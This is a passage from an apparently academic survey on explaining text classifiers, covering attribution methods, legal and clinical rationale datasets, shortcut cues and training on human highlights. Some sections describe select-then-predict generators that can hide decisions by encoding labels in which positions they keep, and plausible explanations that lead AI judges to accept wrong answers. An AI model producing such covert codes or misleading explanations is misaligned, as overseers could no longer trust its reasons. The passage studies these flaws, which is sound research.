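Brandl and Eberle also scored the reviews and news articles with gradient times input and relevance propagation. These post-hoc scores often favoured formatting, such as the special token that marks the beginning of a text, and, in the news articles, source names such as "Reuters" and "CNN". People tended to mark passages that told a story, such as "One year I was pregnant", while the models tended to select facts and figures. Masking the words the models had selected lowered the probability of the correct answer fastest. But Brandl and Eberle had first sorted those words by their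 measured effect on the output, and masking the same words in random order had a weaker effect. They did not sort the words chosen by attribution scores this way, so the result is only weak evidence that a model's own account is more faithful.

### What training rewards

A classifier's evidence differs from an expert's reasons most basically because training rewards correct labels, however the classifier arrives at them. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, observed this mismatch in classifiers that predict whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. They trained three BERT variants on the facts of each case, then trained versions that also received the text of the relevant article of the Convention. Adding the article raised the F1 score from about 66 to 74 percent but hardly changed the classifiers' agreement with two human-rights lawyers,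 measured with integrated gradients. Kappa was about 0.12 with one lawyer and between 0.09 and 0.10 with the other, with or without the article.

Some datasets contain labels that nothing in the text supports. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) studied classifiers that assign standard diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. Its annotators, who had medical degrees, found no supporting text for 199 of the 2,422 codes in 150 summaries, mostly because of errors in the original coding. If the training data contain similar errors, a classifier can reduce its loss on those codes only by using words that no doctor would accept as evidence.

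Training data can also contain cues that predict the label but have no bearing on the question. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examines a dataset in which about 2,600 of 7,000 training cases were inadmissible. The Court had rejected these cases on formal grounds without examining the complaint, but the dataset labelled them as non-violations. The facts of an inadmissible case almost always begin with a stock sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In admissible cases, that information is in a separate section, which the dataset leaves out. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation flipped the predicted label.

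Paragraph numbers also predicted the outcome, because they are lower in the facts of inadmissible cases, though no lawyer would cite one as a reason for finding a violation. When T.Y.S.S and colleagues deleted the numbers from the test cases, the classifier's F1 score fell from 81 to 51 percent.

To remove such cues, the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers and used simple decision trees to find the most predictive words. A specialist in the Court's case law then identified which of these words were legally irrelevant. Finally, the researchers retrained the main network alongside a set of small networks, which were trained to recover the irrelevant words, the length of the text and the country concerned from the main network's internal vectors. The main network was trained to predict the outcome while preventing the small networks from recovering this information.

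The table shows what percentage of the paragraphs scored highest by integrated gradients had also been marked by an expert. For each case, the researchers selected as many top-scoring paragraphs as the expert had marked.

| Prediction | Overlap, random paragraphs | Overlap, original | Overlap, retrained | F1, original | F1, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 28.2 | 29.7 | 34.5 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
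| Which articles the state violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 46.0 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| The same, given the applicant's allegations | 36.7 | 41.4 | 44.9 | 68.2 | 69.3 |

The original classifier did little better than random selection. Retraining helped, but fewer than half of the top paragraphs matched the expert's. The size of the gain is uncertain because each task had at most 50 annotated cases.

The F1 scores suggest that mismatch also arises because quite different classifiers can fit the same data. The original and retrained networks are about equally accurate but rely on different parts of the text. For example, suppose that every unfair clause in a training set contains both "terminate" and "without notice", and no fair clause contains either. The either-cue classifier, the both-cues classifier and a classifier that ignores "terminate" would all label the training set correctly. A lawyer's reasoning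 may resemble one of these, but the loss does not favor that one over the others.

### When the method misreports the model

An odd-looking highlight may also come from the attribution method. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tested two methods on a BERT classifier for human-rights cases. MaRC gives each token a value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the values until the selected words form a short set of connected phrases that preserves the prediction, while the remaining words do not. ISR tries several attribution methods and passage lengths on each text and keeps the combination with the largest effect on the output.

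A legal expert then read only the extracted passages from ten cases in which the Court had found a violation. The expert judged whether the passages supported that finding and whether they were sufficient to reach it. ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine cases and MaRC's in seven. MaRC had nevertheless done well on deletion tests, scoring 0.78 for comprehensiveness against 0.45 for random words, and 0.61 for sufficiency against 0.25. (In this version of sufficiency, higher is better.)

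Many of the passages were fragments. ISR extracted "agreement . 7 . on" and "family . 12 . on 15" from a Russian case about the ownership of a flat. A second expert, who knew that the Court had found a violation, had marked whole paragraphs or long passages in the same ten cases. These came to less text overall than MaRC's selections but were far more useful to the first expert.

ISR selects short runs of consecutive tokens and ignores where sentences begin and end, so even if the classifier had used a legally important word, the reader might have seen it without the rest of its sentence. The highlights therefore don't prove that the classifier decides cases on nonsense. The faithfulness tests were also inconsistent. When Namazov and colleagues removed the highlighted words and retrained the classifier, ISR did better than MaRC, and plain attention weights did best.

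The fragments may still reveal a flaw in the classifier. Of the 25 from the Russian case, 14 include what appears to be a paragraph number, the kind of cue that misled the 2022 classifier. Namazov and colleagues had excluded inadmissible cases, which caused the earlier problem, so the numbers may be harmless here. Deleting the numbers and rerunning the classifier would show whether it uses them.

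### Experts who disagree with each other

A classifier can't match the expert's reasons if experts give different ones. The two lawyers in the study by Xu and colleagues marked the facts of 40 cases, separately for each article that the applicant said the state had violated. Across the 76 combinations of case and article, their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.24 (range −0.03 to 0.56). The classifiers' scores of 0.09 to 0.12 are still low, but it is fairer to compare them with 0.24 than with 1, which would be perfect agreement.

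Much of the disagreement came from a lack of information about the legal question. Kappa averaged 0.09 for allegations missing from the Court's database, many of them secondary to the main complaint, and 0.28 for the rest. It was also low for Article 6, the right to a fair trial, which has many parts. The lawyers had to decide for themselves which part was at issue, and the passages they marked depended on that decision.

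Surprisingly, the two lawyers agreed more about which passages were relevant when they predicted different outcomes. Xu and colleagues suggest that the lawyers picked the same facts but interpreted them differently. If so, even a perfect match between a classifier's highlights and a lawyer's would not show that the classifier reached its decision in the same way.

Medical annotators disagree, as do people who label hate speech. In the hospital study, a second annotator checked part of the work, and the words the two annotators chose matched with an F1 score of 53 percent. Three attention-based classifiers scored 3 to 5 percent against the annotations, while Gemini 2 Flash, a language model that Li and colleagues asked to find the evidence, scored 30 percent.

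The classifiers' low score is partly due to the length of their highlights. They highlighted 200 tokens, while the annotators marked about 13 per code on average. If the 200 tokens are for a single code, even a highlight that included all 13 marked tokens would score only about 12 percent. Length does not explain the whole gap, though, because one of the classifiers still scored only 8 to 10 percent when Li and colleagues limited highlights to 50 tokens and used only the 50 most common codes.

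### Reasons that are not in the text

Experts also judge a text by standards that the text does not contain. Ruggeri and colleagues list 28 reasons why a termination clause may be unfair. Two of them apply to the Academia.edu clause, and one of these is that the clause "does not state the grounds for termination". A highlighter can mark the words "without prior notice", but it cannot mark grounds that are missing from the text.

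The complaint about missing grounds would no longer apply if Academia.edu added the words "if the user breaches these Terms" to the clause. But the amended clause would still contain every word of the original, so neither a person nor a program can show that the original lacks grounds just by highlighting words in it.

Highlighting "at any time" comes close to showing that a termination clause states no grounds, since the phrase suggests that the company can do as it likes. But a company can reserve the right to act at any time and still list its grounds. Ruggeri and colleagues have a separate entry for clauses that allow termination for any reason, and those clauses contain objectionable words that can be highlighted. Highlighting the whole clause helps only readers who already know that a fair clause would state grounds.

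A classifier can respond to an absence even though a highlight can't show it. Let t equal 1 if a clause allows termination and g equal 1 if it states grounds, and suppose the classifier computes

f = t × (1 − g)

The Academia.edu clause provides for termination (t = 1) but states no grounds (g = 0), so its score is 1. If the attribution method uses an empty text as its baseline, where t and g are both 0, only t changes and "terminate" gets all the credit. If the baseline is a termination clause that states grounds, where t and g are both 1, only g changes and the missing grounds get all the credit. The second attribution is right, but software that colours the words of the clause can't show it, because the missing grounds don't correspond to any word in the clause.

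To test whether a real classifier responds to missing grounds, an engineer has to add words instead of deleting them. If adding "if the user breaches these Terms" substantially lowers the probability of "unfair", and adding an irrelevant phrase of similar length does not, the classifier probably responds to missing grounds. *JPO* (2026), which presents a language model that predicts criminal judgments, describes a related test. Legal collaborators changed one decisive fact in each of 500 test cases, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of drugs, so that the outcome should change. Such tests need someone who knows which changes matter in law.

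Even then, the classifier might have no information about why grounds for termination matter. The lawyers are concerned that consumers invest time in a service and store their content there, so they have an interest in the contract lasting and need time to move elsewhere if it ends. Neither the clause nor the label "unfair" includes this reasoning. A network could learn that termination clauses without an "if" tend to be unfair, which would be a useful rule but not the lawyers' reason.

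### Whether a mismatch is a fault

A highlight that an expert rejects may reveal a shortcut, as the paragraph numbers did, or it may accurately reflect a model that works differently from a person. Brandl and Eberle point out that language models need the token at the start of a text for their internal processing, so a high score for that token may be accurate but useless to someone who wants to know why an article counts as evidence of forced labour.

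The high scores for "Reuters" are harder to interpret. Brandl and Eberle used general-purpose models without training them on the task, so the models are unlikely to have learned to associate the news agency with a label, as a classifier fine-tuned on these articles might have. The word may matter to the model in some other way, or relevance propagation may overstate its importance. Replacing "Reuters" with another agency's name would show whether the answer depends on it.

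If a classifier really does use an unexpected word, whether that is a fault depends on what the classifier is for. A company that filters spam may not mind an odd cue that keeps working, but a court may not use some information, however well it predicts the outcome. For example, the European Court of Human Rights receives complaints about certain violations more often against some countries than others, so the country's identity can help a classifier. T.Y.S.S and colleagues note that a judge may not decide a case on that basis.

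A model can highlight much the same evidence as people and still classify poorly. Gemma 3 agreed with the annotators most closely on all of Brandl and Eberle's datasets, but it had the lowest F1 score of the four models at detecting abuse of vulnerability, 0.25 against 0.57 for Mistral. The comparison of highlights included only texts that a model had classified correctly, so its mistakes did not affect its measured agreement.

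### What plausible explanations do to readers

Developers often hope that an explanation will help users notice when a model is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 participants, who judged the sentiment of beer or book reviews or answered questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation.

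On beer reviews, unaided people were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People's accuracy was 89 percent when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw the words LIME ranked as most important. Explanations brought no significant improvement over confidence alone on any of the three tasks, which were beer reviews, book reviews and law school questions. For beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to help when the answer was correct and hurt when it was wrong, because people became more likely to accept it either way. For book reviews, however, people did somewhat better with an explanation when the AI was wrong.

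The law school questions are especially informative because Bansal and colleagues, not the AI, wrote the explanations. They adapted a textbook for the correct answers and invented a supporting argument for each wrong one. The arguments were therefore plausible but not at all faithful, and they still made people more likely to follow bad advice.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used questions whose answers participants could not check. High school graduates saw DeepSeek R1's answers to eight difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generated before answering) or a summary of the trace. Others saw arguments that another model wrote afterwards, either for the answer or both for and against it. The percentages below are calculated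 from the published accuracy figures.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 53 |
| Reasoning trace | 76 | 55 |
| Summary of the trace | 65 | 52 |
| Arguments for the answer | 75 | 58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The table supports this only in part. The trace raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2, and overall accuracy was 60 percent with either the trace or two-sided arguments. The 25 people in each group judged about 100 wrong answers in total, so differences of around five points could easily be due to chance. One-sided arguments led to the most acceptance of wrong answers, which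 fits the larger experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

Readers may not be able to tell when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw only one explanation trusted it as much when it was unfaithful as when it was genuine.

Explanations can also mislead AI systems that check answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that judge whether an answer is correct. The models rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plain explanation. When a model had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without seeing an explanation, adding a plausible explanation led it to accept the answer 36 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for an explanation that gave no support. Explanations written to persuade had about the same effect as plain ones, so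 an explanation can mislead a judge even if nobody intended it to.

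## Classifiers that pick out or are taught the relevant passages

If readers can't tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one, a developer could try to build a classifier whose highlights have to be faithful. One way is to give the part that predicts the label only the highlighted words. Another is to train the classifier on passages that people have marked, in the hope that it learns to rely on the same evidence.

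### Selecting words before classifying them

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, took the first approach. Their model has two networks. The generator reads the whole text and decides whether to keep each word. The encoder makes the prediction from the kept words alone. Nobody shows the generator which words to keep, so it learns this from the correct answers and two penalties.

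Let zₜ equal 1 if the generator keeps word t and 0 if it drops it. For a text x with the correct answer y, a selection z costs

cost(z) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the encoder's squared error, used because Lei and colleagues predicted ratings. A classifier would use its usual loss instead. The second term penalizes every word kept. The third penalizes every switch between kept and dropped words, so it favors phrases over scattered words.

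Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. If the generator keeps six words from the middle of the Academia.edu clause and no two are neighbours, there are 12 switches and the penalties total 6λ₁ + 24λ₁ = 30λ₁. The phrases "at any time" and "without prior notice" also contain six words but produce only four switches, for a total of 14λ₁. Also keeping the "and" between them lowers the total to 11λ₁. A word can therefore be highlighted because it lowers the total penalty, even if it isn't evidence of anything.

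Training the generator takes a special method, because a word is either kept or dropped and the usual gradient cannot pass through such a choice. The generator therefore outputs probabilities, and training minimises the average cost of the selections drawn from them. With θ for the generator's parameters, the gradient of that average is

E[ cost(z) · ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ ]

The software estimates this by drawing a few selections for each text and computing the loss for each one. Every update lowers the probability of high-loss selections more than that of low-loss ones, so the generator gradually shifts towards the latter. This technique, called REINFORCE, comes from reinforcement learning.

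Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews whose writers had rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. For 994 of the reviews, annotators had noted which aspect each sentence described. The table shows the percentage of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. The models selected about 13 percent of the text for appearance and 7 percent each for smell and palate.

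| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-counting classifier (SVM) | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Generator and encoder | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

This was an impressive result in 2016, especially as the model had never seen a human highlight. The criterion is lenient, though, since even "the" counts as correct if it is in the right sentence. Lei and colleagues also made the data easier by training on a subset of reviews in which the ratings of different aspects were less correlated. In the full collection, these ratings had an average correlation of 63.5 percent, so praise for the taste helps to predict the rating for smell. Using the subset removed much of that shortcut.

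### What the generator can hide

Researchers often call such models faithful by construction because the encoder cannot use a word it never receives. This is a stronger guarantee than attention weights offer. But the generator reads the whole text, and the highlight does not show why it kept some words and dropped others.

In the worst case, the generator predicts the label and uses the selection to encode it. It could keep the first word of every unfair clause and the last word of every fair one, and the encoder would learn which label each position stands for. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that such a code is the best solution for a wide class of jointly trained models. If the text fully determines the label, there are no more labels than input features, and the penalty grows with the number of features kept, then the optimal selector keeps at most one feature per text. The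 penalty was meant to make highlights readable, but it contributes to the problem because it is smaller for a one-word code than for "at any time and without prior notice". Hiding the positions from the encoder would not prevent this, since the generator could keep a comma for one label and a full stop for the other.

The proof describes the optimum, which training may never reach. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for signs of such codes in trained models, including Lei and colleagues' model and FRESH, which trains the selector before the predictor. They gave a second network only the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without any words, and had it guess each model's decision.

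| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, sentences) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Elec (reviews of electronics) | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |
| AG News (topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |

The positions alone carry information about the decision, though this need not be a code. Reviewers may put their verdict in a different place when they dislike a film, and if a model gives one label more often than the others, a network can beat chance by always guessing that label. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the test does not prove that the predictor uses the pattern, but it does show that nothing guarantees that the predictor ignores it.

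They also counted the punctuation marks, capital letters and tokens in the highlighted text. A small network used these counts to predict 57.8 percent of the decisions that Lei and colleagues' model made on IMDB. The same counts for the full reviews gave 51.2 percent, so the selection had made the punctuation more informative than it was in the original text.

A selection can also mislead without any code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting, although the writer is "disappointed" that it is so short. Suppose "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, and the selector has learned from human highlights, which would rarely include that word. The selector could predict "negative" from "Iran" and then pass on "disappointed", which reliably produces that label. The highlight looks sensible, but replacing "Iran"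 with "Hawaii" would change the prediction.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* notes a related problem with words that determine which other words matter. "At any time" is harmless when a clause lets the user cancel but suspicious when it lets the company cancel. A generator could check who has the right to terminate and keep "at any time" only if it is the company. The encoder would then predict that a clause is unfair whenever it receives the phrase, and the highlight would omit the word that shows who can terminate.

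The generator also has to make part of the decision where readers can't see it if a select-then-predict classifier is to get the label right when something is missing, as in the lawyers' complaint about missing grounds. An encoder that receives only "at any time and without prior notice" can't determine whether the rest of the clause states grounds for termination. Only the generator can check, and it can pass the result to the encoder only through the words it selects.

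### Attempts to close the gap

Training the two networks separately, as FRESH does, prevents them from jointly learning a code. In the table above, the positions still revealed something about FRESH's decisions, though less than about those of Lei and colleagues' model on four of the five datasets. FRESH's selector also learns from the labels, so it can still make the decision first and choose words to match. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that, to avoid this, a selector would have to summarise the text without access to the task, and they knew of no model that did.

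Selection also tends to reduce accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg compared the error rates of three such models with those of similar classifiers that read the full text. The selection models' error rates were between 0 and 199 percent higher. For Lei and colleagues' model on IMDB, the increase was 22 percent, which would turn an error rate of 10 percent into 12.2 percent. The network designs were not always the same, so these figures only roughly indicate how much selection reduces accuracy.

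Their own fix reverses the order, so the classifier labels the full text first. A selector then looks for a highlight, and the classifier reads the highlight alone to check that it gives the same label. They fine-tuned BERT on randomly highlighted texts as well as complete ones so that it could handle fragments. Accuracy can't suffer, because the decision uses the whole text. A code can't influence the decision either, because the classifier has already made it.

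The drawback is that the classifier no longer decides from the highlight alone, so the method is a post-hoc explanation with a built-in sufficiency test, and it has the weaknesses of that test. With the either-cue classifier, "terminate" alone would pass, although "without notice" would have been enough too. And if a classifier labels an empty text "fair", an empty highlight passes for every clause it labels fair. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that many different highlights can pass, so they look for one that explains why the classifier chose its label over a particular alternative. They present the highlight as evidence for the decision, not a complete account of it, which is a weaker claim than faithfulness by construction, but one the method can support.

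### Teaching a classifier with human highlights

The second approach starts with passages that people have highlighted. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, trained a network on sentences that annotators had marked as support for a label. The network first estimates the probability that each sentence is evidence for the positive label, evidence for the negative label, or neither. It then multiplies each sentence's vector by the larger of the first two probabilities, adds the results, and classifies the document from the sum.

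They tested it on film reviews and on four questions about the reliability of clinical trials, such as whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random. The network was 2 to 6 percentage points more accurate than a similar one trained without highlights, for example 90.4 percent versus 87.1 percent on the film reviews.

Zhang and colleagues also say that, by construction, the sentences with the highest probabilities are the ones the model relied on most. This doesn't follow, because a sentence's weight, like an attention weight, is not its contribution to the prediction. The trial reports have about 300 sentences each. If one sentence gets a weight of 0.9 and the other 299 get 0.01 each, those 299 have a combined weight of almost 3 and could easily affect the prediction more than the one shown as the explanation.

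Later methods add a second term to the training loss that penalises a classifier for using or displaying the wrong words. A typical version is

L = L(label) + β · (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − rᵢ)²

Here n is the number of words, aᵢ is the classifier's attention weight or attribution for word i, and rᵢ is 1 if people highlighted the word and 0 if they didn't. The first term is the ordinary loss for the label, and β sets how much the match with the highlights counts.

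The choice of attribution score matters a great deal. *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses occlusion scores. Its method, CREX, deletes phrases from the training texts and penalises the network whenever deleting something outside the highlight changes its output. This penalty could miss a pair of redundant shortcuts, because deleting one leaves the other to support the label. CREX therefore also deletes the entire highlight and rewards the network for becoming less confident, which won't happen if a shortcut still supports the label.

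Du and colleagues trained three kinds of network on 1,500 film reviews, then tested them on held-out reviews from the same collection and on two other collections, Kaggle and Polarity. Each cell shows accuracy after ordinary training, followed by accuracy after training with CREX.

| Network | Same collection | Kaggle | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 93.7 and 93.8 | 74.3 and 78.4 | 60.7 and 63.2 |
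| LSTM | 93.2 and 94.3 | 73.6 and 75.7 | 62.6 and 63.8 |
| Self-attention | 94.7 and 94.5 | 74.7 and 75.2 | 64.8 and 65.7 |

The networks' occlusion scores also moved closer to the human highlights. The networks' accuracy changed on unfamiliar reviews but hardly changed on familiar ones. CREX must have changed what the networks compute, because changing only what they display could not have affected their accuracy.

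It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the highlights. When Du and colleagues gave the convolutional network no highlights and only penalised it for spreading its occlusion scores over many words, accuracy on Kaggle still rose by 1.4 points, about a third of the full gain. Wrong highlights reduced accuracy more than missing ones did. Making 10 percent of the highlights wrong lowered accuracy considerably on the other collections, while highlighting 500 reviews helped about as much as highlighting 1,500. The sensitivity to wrong highlights is worrying for legal texts, where one lawyer often highlights passages that another would leave out.

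### Costs and benefits in later studies

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, measured how much accuracy classifiers lose when they learn from human highlights. They added a loss that trains the classifier to give the correct label a high score when given only the highlighted words and a low score when given random words from the same text. This loss doesn't use an attribution method. They varied its weight to produce a range of classifiers for each task, then compared each one's accuracy with the agreement between LIME's scores and the human highlights. They measured agreement as the area under the precision–recall curve, which reaches 100 percent if LIME ranks every highlighted word above all the others.

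For hate speech, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, lost 0.8 points of accuracy and gained 1.1 points of agreement. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies gained 7.0 points of agreement but lost 9.4 points of accuracy. On film reviews and tweets, accuracy changed by less than 0.6 points, and agreement rose by 0.4 to 1.3. Resck and colleagues picked these classifiers by hand from their results on the test data, so the trade-offs probably look a little better than they would on new texts.

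For the BERT-type models, the new loss adjusted only the output layer and not the layers beneath it, where words exchange information. This may be why the gains are so small. Sufficiency improved more than agreement did, but that may only be because the extra loss trains the classifier on isolated fragments, which sufficiency tests also use.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to making plausibility a goal, because a system that has learned to be convincing may persuade users to accept a wrong decision. Resck and colleagues reply that they never train the explanation method and only change how the classifier decides. This reply works for LIME, whose scores depend on the classifier's outputs, but it is much weaker for a loss that acts directly on the scores users will see.

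Passages highlighted by medical specialists have been disappointing as training data. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a classifier had to sort 128,649 pathology reports by the part of the body where the cancer began. Specialists had highlighted 99,125 passages that supported the diagnosis. Metzner and colleagues added 96,679 of these to the training data as short extra examples, then compared the result with adding the same number of complete reports.

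| Training data | Accuracy, standard model | Accuracy, model with phrase-level attention |
|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 88.5 | 90.0 |
| Reports and highlighted passages | 88.8 | 90.4 |
| Reports and additional reports | 90.3 | 90.8 |

They recommend that annotators who want better accuracy label more reports instead of highlighting passages in old ones. In preliminary experiments, using the highlights to guide attention worked even less well than adding them as examples. The classifier's attention overlapped most with the specialists' passages after it was trained on them, but for one of its two attention mechanisms, training on additional reports produced a similar overlap.

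Another of their experiments shows that a classifier can find the right diagnosis without the passages that specialists highlighted. The model with phrase-level attention reached 90.0 percent accuracy when trained on full reports, 90.0 percent when trained on reports without those passages, and 78.0 percent when trained on the passages alone. The passages make up only about 4 percent of a report, and the rest probably mentions the same organ many times.

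Models can provide the guidance instead of people. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains RoBERTa to recognise what a customer wants, with a loss that pulls its integrated-gradients score for each word towards a target. The targets combine earlier integrated-gradients scores with two sets of scores from a larger language model. For one of these sets, the method shows the language model all the possible labels, hides random words in the request, and measures how the correct label's probability changes. This should favour words that distinguish similar requests, such as "check" when a user asks about an alarm instead of setting one.

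Accuracy on Banking77, a set of questions to a bank, rose only from 92.6 to 93.5 percent, but it rose from 70.3 to 85.0 percent on altered questions that contained keywords from a different category. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also improved. Part of the gain on altered questions may be due to the test's design, since the same scoring method supplied the keywords and some of the targets.

A simpler version used only integrated-gradients scores from an earlier copy of RoBERTa trained on the same data. It used no outside information about which words were relevant, yet it raised accuracy on the altered questions to 77.9 percent. This result and the one Du and colleagues got without highlights suggest that some of the benefit comes from constraining the attributions at all, whether or not an expert would agree with them.

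### Using the evidence or displaying it

A study of hate speech from May 2026 shows how far the display can improve while the rest stays much the same. Muscato and colleagues compared several ways of training BERT on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts in which three annotators labelled each post and highlighted their evidence. All three methods in the table use the highlights:

- **HateXplain's original method** pulls BERT's attention towards the average of the annotators' highlights.
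- **Masked rationale prediction** first trains BERT to fill in highlights that are partly hidden, then trains it on the labels alone.
- **Supervised rational attention** uses the squared-error loss given above on the weights of a single attention head.

IoU-F1 measures overlap with the human highlights, based on the number of words two highlights share divided by the number that appear in either.

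| Training method | Accuracy | IoU-F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain's original method | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Masked rationale prediction | 0.704 | 0.141 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| Supervised rational attention | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

Overlap rose from 0.120 to 0.539 with almost no change in accuracy. Both methods had learned from human highlights, so the gain came from how they used them. The area under the precision–recall curve, which scores how words are ranked instead of applying a cut-off, rose less, from 0.626 to 0.753.

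The faithfulness scores are mixed. Sufficiency improved, so the highlighted words alone now preserve the prediction. But deleting them lowers the label's probability no more than before, and the method with the highest comprehensiveness has one of the lowest overlaps. Sufficiency could also improve without any change in how the classifier decides, because human highlights in this dataset tend to contain slurs and insults, which probably produce the label in any hate-speech classifier. An attention head that learns to attend to these words will get a good sufficiency score even if the other heads work as before.

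There is good reason to suspect this, because the loss acts directly on only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, the same head that supplies the highlight for the evaluation. Training could reduce the loss by adjusting that head while the others carry the same information as before. The occlusion penalty in CREX is much harder to satisfy this way because it depends on how removing words changes the output.

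The human highlights are not a firm standard. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators that is read in the same way as Cohen's kappa, was 0.49 for the highlights and 0.42 for the labels. In a Portuguese dataset of comments about politicians, two experts reached an alpha of 0.62 for highlights, and supervised rational attention achieved an overlap of 0.716.

An engineer could test whether training on human highlights changes how a network classifies texts or only which words it highlights. This would involve training the same network with and without the extra loss, then deleting the same human-marked words from the same test texts. If the probability falls further in the version trained on highlights, that version relies more on the marked words. If it falls equally far in both, the training has probably changed which words the network highlights without making it rely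 on them more. This can't be determined from Muscato and colleagues' scores, because each method's deletion test removes the words that its own attention selected.

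## Classifiers that compare the text with expert-written reasons

Highlighting words in the Academia.edu clause cannot express the lawyers' complaint that it gives no grounds for termination, however well the classifier is trained. The researchers who collected such complaints tried storing them in the classifier as ordinary sentences, so that it could display the ones that match each new clause. The user then sees a reason that a lawyer wrote, but that reason explains the decision only if the classifier would have been less sure of the label without it.

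### The contracts and the lawyers' reasons

The CLAUDETTE project, named from "clause detecter", involves lawyers and computer scientists at the European University Institute, the University of Bologna and several other universities. Its starting point is that consumers rarely read online contracts. *Deep Learning for Detecting and Explaining Unfairness in Consumer Contracts* (Lagioia, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments in which people spent under a minute scrolling through terms that would have taken at least 15 minutes to read. Consumer organisations can challenge unfair terms but lack the resources to pursue them all. The project's original classifier, a support vector machine (SVM) trained on 50 contracts, flagged suspicious clauses but gave no reasons.

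*Detecting and explaining unfairness in consumer contracts through memory networks* (Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues, 2021) uses 100 contracts that four legal experts had analysed over 18 months. Of the 21,063 sentences, 2,346 (11.1 percent) contain a clause that is potentially or clearly unfair in at least one of eight categories. The researchers wrote reasons for five of the categories and left out the other three, where almost every unfair clause had the same reason.

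| Category | Unfair clauses | Contracts | Expert reasons | Example of a reason, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limitation of liability | 629 | 98 | 19 | The provider is not liable even if it knew that damage was possible |
| Unilateral termination | 420 | 93 | 28 | The clause refers to grounds set out elsewhere |
| Unilateral changes | 344 | 97 | 7 | Consumers must check the terms regularly for updates |
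| Content removal | 216 | 83 | 17 | The provider can delete content without letting the user retrieve it |
| Arbitration | 106 | 43 | 8 | An arbitrator decides all disputes instead of a court |

(Two of the liability reasons share an identifier, and the published statistics imply that the network stored only 18.)

A clause can have several reasons. The lawyers linked seven to one sentence from the file-storage company Box. The sentence excludes liability for lost data, lost profits and damage to reputation, among other things, even if someone had warned the company about them.

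Many of the reasons are less detailed than what a lawyer would tell a client. The one for DeviantArt's clause is only that the company may close accounts that have been dormant for a set time, which does not explain why the practice might be unfair. In their article, the researchers make a fuller argument about the time and content that users invest, but they left it out of the sentences they gave to the network.

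### Why they stored plain sentences

A programmer could instead have written the complaint about missing grounds as a rule in formal logic:

for every clause x: terminates(x) and not states_grounds(x) → unfair(x)

If a classifier had to obey this rule, anyone could check when the rule applied. But someone would first have to define what counts as stating grounds. A company might reserve the right to terminate "for technical reasons", for any reason, or for reasons listed in another document. The lawyers treat each of these as a separate problem, and a program would also have to recognise each one in the wording of a contract.

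Another option was a knowledge graph, which stores facts as labelled links between entities. This works well for facts such as which company owns which website, but less well for legal arguments. Ruggeri and colleagues note that experts' justifications mix abstract concepts, common sense and unstated references to other sources, and that separating these would often take a lot of preparation. Writing the reasons in plain English avoids that work and lets a lawyer add one without learning a formal language.

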